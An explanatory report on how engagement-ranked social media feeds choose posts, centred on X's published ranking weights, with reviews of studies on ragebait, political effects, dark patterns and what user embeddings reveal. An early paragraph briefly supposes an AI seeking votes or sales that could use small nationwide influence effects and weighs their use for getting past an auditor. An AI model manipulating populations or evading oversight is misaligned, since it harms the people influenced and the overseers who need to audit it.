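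A small effect can produce a large total when the audience is large. Researchers estimated that the 2010 voting reminder produced hundreds of thousands of votes, while the 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida. The reminder went to supporters of every party, so it may not have helped any of them. A company that showed it only to one party's supporters could have affected a close race.

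The same figures imply very little control over individuals. Facebook's reminder raised a person's chance of voting by less than half a percentage point on average. Some people may have been much easier to influence than others, but the experiment could not identify them, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done without the reminder. An AI that wanted more votes or sales across a whole country could gain a lot from effects of this size, but they would be of little use for getting past one particular auditor.

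## How does a feed choose posts by predicting reactions?

A/B testing usually picks one version of a page for everyone, while a feed uses a reaction model to choose posts for each person every time they open the app. The "For You" feed on X (formerly Twitter) is the best large example to study because the company has published much of the feed's code.

Twitter first released ranking code in March 2023. Messing called the release "highly redacted, incomplete" in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*. But the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* described the code as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use.

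In January 2026 Elon Musk, who owns X, promised to publish the current code and update it every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* reported that the January release withheld the weights, the numbers that set how much each predicted reaction counts. Roberg found that the May release still lacked the file containing them (*xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*). X included the weights in August, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Nobody outside X can confirm that the company runs exactly this code.

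### From thousands of posts to 35

The main steps appear in xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide that Musk's AI company published with the code. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August release, adds the numbers. When a user opens the feed, the software does roughly the following:

1. It looks up what the user recently liked, replied to and shared, and which accounts they follow.
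2. It gathers a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers.
3. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts or containing words that the user has muted.
4. For each remaining post, it predicts the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, report it, and so on.
5. It multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results.
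6. It adjusts the totals, for example to keep one author from filling the feed.
7. It takes the top 50 posts, drops any that fail a final check for spam or rule-breaking, and shows 35.

To find posts by strangers, the software turns the user's history into a list of numbers and compares it with a similar list for every post. It multiplies the two lists item by item and adds up the products. Suppose a user's list is (0.9, 0.1). A post with the list (0.8, 0.3) gets 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75, while a post with (0.2, 0.9) gets 0.27, so the first is the better candidate. The real lists are much longer. A small version of the model that xAI released in May uses 256 numbers. Training on past engagement sets these numbers, so nobody decides what each one means.

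The predictions come from a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots. xAI adapted it from its chatbot model, Grok. It uses the user's history to estimate the probability of each action the user might take on a candidate post, so programmers don't have to write a rule that football fans should see football. According to codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, the January version estimated 18 probabilities and how long the user would spend viewing the post.

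The model scores each post independently of the other candidates, which lets X store the scores and reuse them for three minutes. It also prevents the model from planning a sequence, such as showing a mild political post today to make an extreme one more appealing next week. X's published formula has no term for the long-run gain in clicks that Russell describes in *Human Compatible*, though long A/B tests could still favor weights that produce it.

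After adding up the score, the software applies several rules that people wrote. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75% of their score. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the first keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, and the third about 44%, down to a minimum of 25% for later posts. The software can also lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place, and it penalizes posts that closely resemble each other. These rules reflect somebody's idea of a good feed, which the reaction model doesn't predict.

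### The score

The central formula is short:

score = Σ *w*ᵢ × *P*(actionᵢ | user, post)

Here *w*ᵢ is the weight for one action, *P* is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post, and Σ means adding up the results for all the actions.

The marketing agency Foreground Digital (2026) lists the August weights in *X published the real rules of reach*. Copying a post's link has the highest weight, at 20. Replying to the post, quoting it and sending it in a direct message each have a weight of 5, following the author has 4, reposting has 1, and liking it has 0.5. Unwelcome reactions have negative weights: −31.2 for blocking the author, −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for reporting the post. Social Media Today gives the same figures, rounded.

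Suppose the software is comparing two posts for one user. The user agrees with post A and would probably read it, perhaps like it, and scroll on. Post B makes the user angry enough that they might reply. The probabilities below are invented, and the example leaves out the other actions.

| Action | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
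| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 1% | 0.005 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 5% | 0.250 |
| Report | −234 | 0.01% | −0.023 | 0.03% | −0.070 |
| **Score** | | | **0.077** | | **0.185** |

Post B scores more than twice as high, even though the user is ten times less likely to like it and three times more likely to report it. If a stranger wrote post B, the 25% discount would lower its score to 0.139, still well above post A's. No term in the sum measures whether the user is glad to have seen either post.

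The negative weights offer some protection. If the user had a 0.25% chance of tapping "not interested" on post B, and no chance of doing so on post A, the two posts would tie. At 1%, post B would have a negative score and drop to the bottom of the list. A user who regularly taps that button should therefore see much less of what annoys them. Someone who argues instead of tapping it will keep getting posts like B, because the model learns that this person replies to them. Codepointer similarly says that provocative posts go mainly to people who have engaged with such posts before without blocking anyone.

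### Predictions, not counts

As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the weights multiply the *probability* that a particular viewer will do something. A post with 10,000 likes does not get 5,000 points for them, and someone who reports a post does not take 234 points away from it. The same post can have a high score for one user and a negative score for another. After the August release, many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels out 468 likes.

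Even codepointer, after describing the predictions correctly, makes this mistake when explaining why provocative posts succeed, multiplying an imagined post's 10,000 likes and 100 blocks by hypothetical weights. Counts may still matter indirectly. According to codepointer, the model receives data on a post's existing engagement, so a popular post could get higher predictions. Reports could also affect later training or lead X to restrict a post through a separate system.

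According to a comment in the code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how rare it is. Reports are so rare that they would hardly affect the ranking without a huge weight. In the example, a 0.01% chance of a report lowers post A's score by 0.023 points, about half of what a 10% chance of a like adds. Because the weights also reflect rarity, they don't show on their own that X values a copied link 40 times as much as a like.

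### People choose the weights

xAI writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system. That describes how the model makes its predictions, but people still decide what the predictions are for. Machine Learning At Scale, a newsletter, had assumed that the sum with weights tuned by engineers was gone, and then found it in the May code with 22 weighted actions.

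In the 2023 code, a like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 13.5, and a reply that the post's author then engaged with 75, according to *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*. The marketing software company PostEverywhere (2026) lists a weight of −369 for a report. A reply had 27 times the weight of a like in 2023 and 10 times in August 2026. This comparison is rough because the two versions use different models and the weights partly make up for how rare each action is.

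X has continued to change the weights. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who reads every release with the help of an AI model, traced the "not interested" weight from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 in early December. The first two steps are increases of exactly 10% and the last is one of 5%, which suggests that somebody was adjusting the weight by hand. Relative to likes, the penalty became slightly lighter between August and December, although Mick presents the latest change as a heavier penalty. The weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so one "not interested" offset about 86 likes in August and 79 in December.

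The code does not show how X's staff decide on these changes. Companies generally tune their feeds to increase measures such as session length, engagement and return visits, because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers, according to another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. A/B tests are an obvious way to do this. The August code can withhold a fixed share of posts from viewers as an experiment, though the share is set to zero in the published version.

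Publishing the weights does not reveal every preference in the system. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* points out that biases that people could once look for in the code may now be inside the trained model. If users have mostly replied to insulting posts, the model will predict replies to insults even though no line of code mentions them.

### How X dealt with provocative posts

The worked example shows how a reply weight can favor "ragebait", posts that attract attention by making people angry, because angry and friendly replies both count as replies. When a user argues with a post, the model predicts more replies from that user to similar posts. Those posts then rank higher, which gives the user more chances to argue.

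X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave much the same explanation in August 2026 in response to a study that found X's feed amplified posts at odds with users' stated values. According to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait and that the company knew angry replies were causing people to see more of it. In July, X responded by giving the predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which Bier said had reduced ragebait to about a tenth of its former level.

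The code shows a smaller change. If two users follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when it scores either user's original posts for the other, which makes the weight four times as large, not fifteen times. The weight multiplies only the predicted chance of a reply, so a friend's post gains very little if the user is unlikely to answer it.

In the worked example, this change reverses the ranking if a friend wrote post A and a stranger wrote post B. Post A's 1% chance of a reply is now worth 0.20 points instead of 0.05, which raises the post's total from 0.077 to 0.227. Post B stays at 0.139, and the anger it provokes still adds as many points as before.

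Bier's account of the results is hard to check because X published no data with it, and Bier did not explain how the company identified ragebait or over what period it measured the drop. Bier had stepped down as head of product on August 5, according to Engadget's *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining* (2026), but was still advising X and defending it against criticism. Bier also wrote that the feed no longer favored replies, although the August code still gave a reply to a stranger's post ten times the weight of a like.

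The explanation had changed as well. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) quotes Bier's original announcement from July. In it, Bier called the change a "small tweak" and said that data on mutual follows had been missing from the algorithm, so friends appeared less often among the replies to a user's posts, and the replies felt "more like a battleground with people you don't recognize". *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (Moon, 2026) accordingly reported the change as a boost for replies. In the code, the boost applies to the original post, so more friends see it and can reply. Bier may also have had ragebait in mind, but the July announcement that Hutchinson quotes does not mention it.

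### Did the remedy need knowledge of values?

The ranking software needed only one more number in its formula and a record of whether two accounts follow each other, which X already had. X did not ask users how they felt about arguments or train the model to distinguish an angry reply from a friendly one.

A mutual follow is arguably information about what someone cares about, and Hutchinson describes following an account as an explicit signal of what a person wants to see. Under a broad enough definition, the remedy therefore added a small representation of values. But people also follow each other out of politeness, for work or to gain followers, and a follow does not indicate which of a friend's posts someone would be glad to read. If a friend writes the infuriating post B, its 5% chance of a reply now contributes a full point to its score, which rises from 0.185 to 0.935, more than four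 times the score of the pleasant post A from the same friend. The remedy works only to the extent that people's exchanges with friends are more agreeable than their exchanges with strangers. That may well be true of people in general, but it does not show what a particular user values.

Users were replying and replies earned points, so by the formula's standard nothing was wrong. Someone at X had to decide that a feed full of angry replies was a bad result, guess that conversations with friends would be better, and change the weight. Complaints and requests probably played a part, since Bier mentioned that many users had asked for groups to form more easily around shared interests. As with Amazon's exit surveys, the company had this knowledge and it influenced the product, but it wasn't in the software that chose what each user saw.

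By December, X was preparing a more direct remedy. According to Mick, a spam check using Grok now labels posts that seem to push people to reply, and the code describes the effect: "Predicted replies are not counted when ranking this post in the Home timeline." The ranking software looks up these labels for the top 200 candidates. The final switch is not in the public code, so X may not yet be applying them. This would deal with bait from both friends and strangers. The label still relies on a judgment about the post, so it would be the same for a user who enjoys a good argument and one who regrets every reply.

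## Do engagement-ranked feeds move people away from what they value?

X's ranking formula has no term for whether a user regrets a reply, but researchers can ask users what they want to see and compare the answers with the feed. They can also run experiments to test whether the feed changes what people do or think. These methods can give different results, because someone may dislike half the posts they see without changing their opinions. A user may also change an opinion because a post gave them a good reason, which hardly counts as moving away from what they value.

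### What people say about their own feeds

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users and collected two lists of tweets for each: the first ten the ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw the two lists shuffled together and reported how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

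People choose whom to follow, so the recent tweets reflect their own choices, and any extra anger in the ranked list comes from the ranking. The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (by 0.47 standard deviations), were more partisan (0.24) and contained more hostility between political camps (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. People also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the ranked tweets (0.17).

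Even so, users wanted the ranked tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. They preferred the chronological list only for political tweets, by 0.18. The evidence that Twitter's ranking went against users' wishes is therefore limited to political tweets, and the gap is modest even there. Readers were happier (0.12) and angrier (0.27) after reading the ranked tweets. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back.

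Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. A company that judged the feed by time spent would have kept it, even though its choice of political tweets was less welcome to users.

Ranking feeds by what people say they want has drawbacks too. Milli and colleagues rebuilt each person's feed from their survey answers, scoring a tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten highest. The new feed was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it dropped tweets from the other side. It contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many on the other. With only about 20 tweets to choose from, the researchers could not tell whether people would have welcomed polite posts from their opponents.

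A quick "yes" or "no" to a single tweet is also weak evidence of what someone would endorse on reflection. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) thought about their feeds as a whole, including the balance of perspectives, and weighed trustworthiness against relevance, considerations that ratings of individual tweets don't capture.

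### Comparing the feed with people's values

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, started with people's values instead of individual posts. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American X users how important 19 basic values were to them. The list, which psychologists have tested across cultures, includes caring, tradition and conformity to rules. A language model labeled the values expressed in posts from the accounts each person followed. The researchers then measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed.

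To compare a person's values with those the ranking favored, they used Spearman's rank correlation. It runs from 1, when two rankings agree completely, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / [*n*(*n*² − 1)]

Here *n* is the number of values and *d* is the difference between a value's positions in the two rankings. Suppose a user ranks four values in the order caring, nature, tradition, conformity, and the feed favors them in the order conformity, caring, nature, tradition. The differences are 1, 1, 1 and 3, so Σ*d*² is 12 and ρ is 1 − 72/60, or −0.2. The feed most favors the value the user ranks last, but it keeps the other three in the user's order.

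The values in posts from followed accounts had an average correlation of 0.30 with users' own values, so people tended to follow accounts that shared their values. The values that the ranking promoted had a correlation of −0.15 with users' own. The mismatch was clear for Democrats (−0.23) and slight for Republicans (−0.04). In a replication, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The ranking particularly promoted posts about conformity, security and tradition, and showed fewer posts about caring and dependability.

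Participants did not fully notice the mismatch. The values they thought the feed favored had a weak positive correlation with their own values, 0.16 for Republicans and 0.03 for Democrats. Democrats were right that the feed suited them less than it suited Republicans, but both groups overestimated how well it suited them.

Replies may explain part of the mismatch. The posts people liked and reposted matched their values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was 0.06 among Republicans and −0.07 among Democrats. Replies made up 6.8% of interactions, but the ranking gives them far more weight than likes. People who argue with posts they object to could therefore be causing the model to show them more such posts.

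However, the data on this point are thin. They cover 961 interactions by 149 people over 24 hours, and about 65 of those interactions (6.8%) were replies. Epstein and colleagues recorded feeds without changing them, so they could not rule out other causes. Epstein told 404 Media that X may have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may argue more with posts they disagree with. The paper says others still need to test the mechanism with an experiment. The analysis also left out posts by strangers in the feed.

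In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let people rerank their feeds with a slider for each of the 19 values. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one, with an average correlation of 0.06 on a different scale that also runs from −1 to 1. This suggests that X ranks posts with little regard for users' values, but not systematically against them. The sliders were far from perfect, since people recognized the effect of a single value 72.6% of the time, and of several values together only 61.5% of the time.

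### Turning the ranking on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ranking changes users, which a comparison of feeds cannot show. The experiment took place in the summer of 2023, when X users could choose between the ranked feed and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had previously used the chronological feed, so the experiment turned the ranking on for some people and off for others. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

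| Outcome after seven weeks | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed on ranked | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Average share of policy priorities matching Republicans' | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
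| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

The people who stayed on the chronological feed throughout stand out in every row. The other three groups, which had all used the ranked feed at some point, are close together.

Gauthier and colleagues also combined the survey questions into broader measures. Turning the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved an index of political attitudes 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. The shift in attitudes could plausibly be from 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations. If attitudes follow a bell curve, about 55% of the people who switched to the ranked feed would be more conservative than the average person who did not switch, compared with 50% if the ranking had no effect.

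Turning the ranking off lowered engagement by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be chance, and had no detectable effect on attitudes. More people had started on the ranked feed (3,759) than on the chronological one (1,206), so a small sample does not explain this. Switching feeds in either direction did not change people's party identification or their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly they felt toward their own party than toward the other.

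The direction of the shift fits what the feed contained. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked one had about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal ones. It had 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer from news organizations. Most of the change in attitudes seems to have been among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' attitudes hardly changed, though the sample was too small to compare the groups reliably.

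These results support only part of Russell's account in *Human Compatible*, in which feeds make people's politics more extreme so that their clicks become easier to predict. The ranking changed opinions, but in one direction rather than toward both extremes, and Gauthier and colleagues did not measure whether clicks became more predictable. It is also unclear whether the people whose opinions changed moved away from their values. A voter who becomes more worried about inflation after seven weeks of posts about prices may still want the same things from a government.

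### Why turning it off may change so little

During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw quite different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes related experiments in which reducing reshared posts, posts from like-minded sources or political advertisements also had no effect on political attitudes.

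Many people took these null results as evidence that ranking has little political influence. Gauthier and colleagues suggest instead that people discover new accounts through the ranking, follow some of them, and keep seeing their posts after the ranking is gone. They tested this by examining each person's chronological feed at the end of the experiment. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked one ended up with 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who stayed. The people who switched had chosen to follow those accounts, but they had probably found many of them through the ranking.

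This explanation also fits experiments in which people left a platform entirely, losing both the ranking and the accounts they followed. Deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Deactivating it before the 2020 election lowered support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the study's own threshold for significance.

It is still unproven, because users had chosen their original feeds. The chronological feed was not the default, and the people who chose it may respond differently to what they see. They were older and more educated, for example. Adjusting for such characteristics did not remove the difference between the effects of switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that something they did not measure, such as a desire for control, could explain it. A direct test would need new users with no history on either feed.

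The Meta study's comparison is also disputed. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* points out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking after the 2020 election to slow false claims of voter fraud, so the ranked feed in the study was more cautious than usual for part of the time. This is a serious problem for the study's estimates of misinformation. It seems less likely to explain the null result on attitudes, since turning the ranking off on X in 2023 did not change attitudes either.

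### Changing the order of posts

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and changed what it favors. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to detect posts expressing hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes and move them up or down in people's X feeds for about a week. Polarization changed by about 2 degrees on a "feeling thermometer", a 0-to-100 scale on which people rate how warmly they feel toward each party. According to Milli and colleagues, moving hostile posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared posts.

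Two degrees is a small change on a 100-point scale, but it equals more than three years of the rise in American polarization, which has been about 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. The software analyzed only the content of posts, so it changed how people felt about a party without any information about each user's values.

Stray and colleagues ran a larger and longer test, with 9,386 people using Facebook, Reddit and X on desktop computers for six months around the 2024 election. They compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. Two favored posts showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and one of these also ranked insults and outrage lower. Another replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the parties, and a fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both sides. The last added articles from reliable news organizations.

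Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap in warmth between the parties by about 1.5 degrees. Their effect on the full polarization index was only 0.03 standard deviations. The index was one of ten main outcomes, which raises the chance that a result this small is a fluke. Well-being, news knowledge and support for political violence did not measurably change.

With the new feeds, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X. So a less divisive feed need not reduce engagement much, and may even increase it. The designers had chosen what would be good for people, but users did not clearly prefer the new feeds and reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

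Experiments on existing platforms depend on rankings that outsiders cannot fully inspect. Researchers led by William Brady avoided this problem by building their own feeds on Bluesky, a social network that allows custom ranking. They assigned 2,000 American partisans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, another showed them chronologically, and the third limited the influence of the most extreme and prolific users.

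A summary of *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* reports that, after the election, the engagement feed contained up to 79% more moral outrage and up to 57% more political content than the chronological feed. People on the engagement feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not post, like or share differently. According to the summary, the results rule out large but not small effects on how people engaged with toxic posts, and the researchers detected no change in how extreme their views on issues were. After the election, people on the feed that limited extreme users enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed.

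An engagement feed can distort what people believe about others while leaving their own opinions and conduct mostly unchanged. This may still matter a lot, since someone who overestimates how much their opponents are hated could come to think that hatred is normal.

### Using an app more than one wants to

Many people also say that they spend too long on social media, which is different from disliking particular posts. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) tested whether they mean it in an experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some participants received an app that let them limit their own future screen time. They could ignore it without penalty, yet it reduced their use of social media and similar apps by about 16%. The limits should have made no difference if participants had already been using these apps as much as they wanted.

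Allcott and colleagues paid other participants to use the apps less for three weeks. These participants kept using the apps less after the payments stopped, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. The researchers fitted an economic model to the results and estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

This is perhaps the best evidence that people act against their own considered wishes on these platforms, because it rests on what they did when they had a way to limit their use, as well as on their survey answers. However, the 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, and the experiment did not change how any feed ranked posts. Notifications, boredom and having a phone within reach could produce the same habit. Netflix's autoplay similarly increases viewing without anyone needing to predict what an individual will like.

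### How much is the user's own choice?

Some researchers think these worries overstate the influence of ranking. People follow partisan accounts, subscribe to extreme channels and click on links from other websites, and a feed that reflects those choices is not steering them. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) calls it a misperception that algorithms are largely responsible for people's exposure to problematic content.

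YouTube is the main example. Researchers who sent automated accounts through the site found that following its recommendations led to increasingly partisan or conspiratorial videos. But browsing records showed that real people mostly reached extreme videos in other ways, such as links on other websites, and did not watch more of them late in long sessions of recommended viewing. Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023), in *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, built a simulation to explain how both findings could be true.

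Their model has 600 users and 600 items on five topics, from far left to far right. Extreme items appeal strongly to a few users and hardly at all to the rest. In each round, the recommender offers a user 20 items that similar users have chosen, and the user picks one. The researchers ran the model with two kinds of user:

- **Users who picked at random**, like the automated accounts, saw more and more extreme items. For those who started with one far-right item, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% over 20 rounds.
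- **Users who picked according to their tastes** chose extreme items *less* often, on average, than they would have if they had picked from the whole catalog without a recommender. Most of them passed over the extreme items, and the recommender learned to offer fewer.

The simulation shows that a recommender can offer extreme material to anyone who blindly follows its suggestions and still not drive real people toward that material. It cannot test Russell's claim that recommenders change people's tastes, because it fixes each user's tastes from the start. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues present the model as a possible explanation of the YouTube findings, not a realistic picture of the site, and suggest that others build models in which the recommender shapes preferences.

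TikTok's feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so users' choices about whom to follow explain much less of what they see than they do on some other platforms. In *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran 323 experiments with automated accounts that had first watched either Democratic or Republican content. They found that TikTok treated the two kinds of account differently in its recommendations. But automated accounts don't skip videos out of boredom, as people do, so this study has the same weakness as the ones on YouTube.

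The objection is strongest against claims that a feed can lead ordinary users in any direction. It is weaker against Milli and colleagues, who compared the ranked feed with posts from accounts that people had already chosen to follow, and still found that the ranked feed showed more anger and that its political tweets were less welcome. The X experiment also complicates the objection, because the ranking influenced whom people chose to follow. Seven weeks on the ranked feed raised the share of people following any conservative account from 8.0% to 11.7%, an increase of fewer than four people in every hundred.

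## Is there really no knowledge of users' values in these systems?

When a feed shows people posts at odds with their values, the system behind it may have no information about those values, or it may have plenty and use it only to predict clicks. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by comparing feeds with survey answers. The information could be in the designers' heads, in the records of which versions worked, or in the model the software has learned from users' behavior.

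The claim that these systems have no knowledge of users' values is least plausible for the designers, more plausible for the learned models, and most plausible for the records. The learned models contain a lot of information about people's interests and some about their politics, but there is little direct evidence that they contain much about deeper values.

### What designers foresee

The usual definitions of dark patterns assume a designer who can anticipate users' objections. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) quotes a definition of "sneaking" as hiding or delaying information so that users take "an action they would likely object to". *Deceptive Patterns as a Sociotechnical Phenomenon* (2026) treats intent as what separates deceptive patterns from bad design, which comes from inexperience or ignorance. According to *Rules Of Engagement* (2022),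 interface designers have developed these tactics deliberately.

A designer who deliberately hides a renewal price knows that customers would rather not pay for a membership they didn't ask for. This knowledge is crude and applies to nearly everyone, and the designer uses it against customers. But it is still information about what they care about, and it shapes the page. If the system includes the whole company, it contains a representation of users' values.

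Definitions can't show how often designers think this way, though, and some companies hardly design anything themselves. Mathur and colleagues counted dark patterns on shopping websites and found 22 outside suppliers that sold them ready-made. A shop owner could install a fake countdown timer from one of these suppliers without knowing why it works. *Deception at Scale* (2025) adds that deceptive design becomes almost inevitable when a company defines success only by business results, and that designers who see the ethical problem often lack the influence to fix it. In such a company, sales figures may explain the final page better than the designers' understanding of users does.

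### Could blind testing find the same designs?

There seems to be no published experiment comparing designers' dark patterns with the results of a blind search, but we can estimate how many visitors such a search would need. Suppose software builds checkout pages at random from five sizes, five colors and four positions for the "decline" link, which allows 100 different pages. Detecting a rise in sign-ups from 10% to 11% takes about 14,700 visitors per page, or about 1.5 million in total. A large retailer could run this test, and the winning page might well have a small, faint link in an unusual place.

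Obstruction is even easier to find. The software could add a confirmation page, count the cancellations, and add another page if the number fell. It could find the hidden-information tactic by deleting one sentence at a time and watching sign-ups. Obstruction and hidden information were among the most effective designs in Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiments, so testing could probably find some of the strongest dark patterns without any information about what customers want.

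Trick questions are much harder to find by random testing. Almost every random string of words is gibberish, so no test with a realistic number of visitors would find a screen where pressing "No, cancel" keeps the plan. Somebody has to write that screen, and they need a good sense of how a hurried person reads. But this is mostly knowledge of language and attention. Knowing what customers would object to probably helps designers find effective tricks sooner, but many tricks don't seem to depend on it.

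A record of past tests may also contain information about users' values that nobody has used. If sign-ups rose by three percentage points when a company removed the price from its page, someone reading the log can infer that some customers didn't want to pay that price, but software can keep the more successful page without making that inference.

### What clicks reveal about a person

Behavior can reveal a good deal about people even when they have said nothing about themselves. In a 2013 study, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal traits from Facebook likes. One measure of such predictions is how often the model ranks a person with a trait above a person without it. Guessing would score 50%. *Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) reports that the Facebook study scored 93% for gender and 85%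 for political party. The Facebook study's predictions of personality were weaker, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.43 with people's questionnaire scores.

Kalimeri's team also tried to predict values. They collected a month of browsing or phone records from 7,633 Americans who had filled in questionnaires, then trained a model on some of them and tested it on the rest. It scored 90% for gender and 70% for telling Democrats from Republicans. For basic values such as tradition and benevolence, it scored only about 60% at telling people who cared more than the median from people who cared less. Some of the clues made sense, such as visits to an animal-rescue website, which were among the main signs that someone cared about suffering.

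A large platform could probably do better. The researchers knew which websites people visited but not which pages they read, whereas a platform records every like, reply and pause. Methods have also improved since 2017. But the researchers suggest that people express values on particular occasions, and often in words, so even more data on everyday browsing may show little of them.

### What a recommender's profiles contain

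Kalimeri's model learned from questionnaire answers, while a recommender usually learns only from behavior. It typically represents each user as an *embedding*, a list of numbers like the ones X uses to find posts by strangers. *Bridging Systems* (2023) says that embeddings describe users' past behavior and, "by implication, their opinions, preferences, and worldview".

Privacy researchers have tested part of this claim by attacking recommenders. An attacker obtains users' embeddings, finds some users who have disclosed a trait, and trains a second model to predict the trait from their embeddings. The attacker can then apply that model to everyone else. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which such attacks worked, and explains that embeddings can encode private traits that do not appear in the training data.

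Even the recommendations a user receives can reveal something about their gender, age and occupation. In *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026), the best predictions for users of a film website were right 76% of the time for gender, 47% for age group and 21% for occupation. Picking at random among the two genders, seven age groups and 21 occupations would be right 50%, 14% and 5% of the time. The gender result may be less impressive than it looks, because if most users were men, always guessing "man" would also beat 50%.

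Researchers at Amazon went beyond single traits. Kozaczuk, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *User Embeddings are Superpositions of Interpretable Behavioral Modes*, argue that an embedding is roughly a weighted sum of a few patterns of behavior:

**u** ≈ Σ *w*ₖ**d**ₖ

Here **u** is the user's embedding, **d**ₖ is the list of numbers for pattern *k*, and *w*ₖ is how much of that pattern the user shows. Suppose "dog lover" is (1, 0.2) and "new parent" is (0.1, 1). A user who is 70% "dog lover" and 30% "new parent" has the embedding (0.73, 0.44). Anyone who knows the two patterns can calculate the 70% and 30% from that embedding.

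In practice the patterns are unknown, so the researchers find them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that rebuilds each embedding from a few entries in a long list of patterns. A language model then compares the histories of users who show a pattern with those of users who don't, and names the pattern. The researchers can then search for groups of users in plain language, even though the embeddings weren't made from text. In tests on two public datasets, the searches did as well as older methods or better.

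These patterns are interests and habits. A dog lover presumably cares about dogs, so such profiles contain some information about what matters to people. But two smokers who buy the same cigarettes at the same times will look the same, even if one is desperate to quit.

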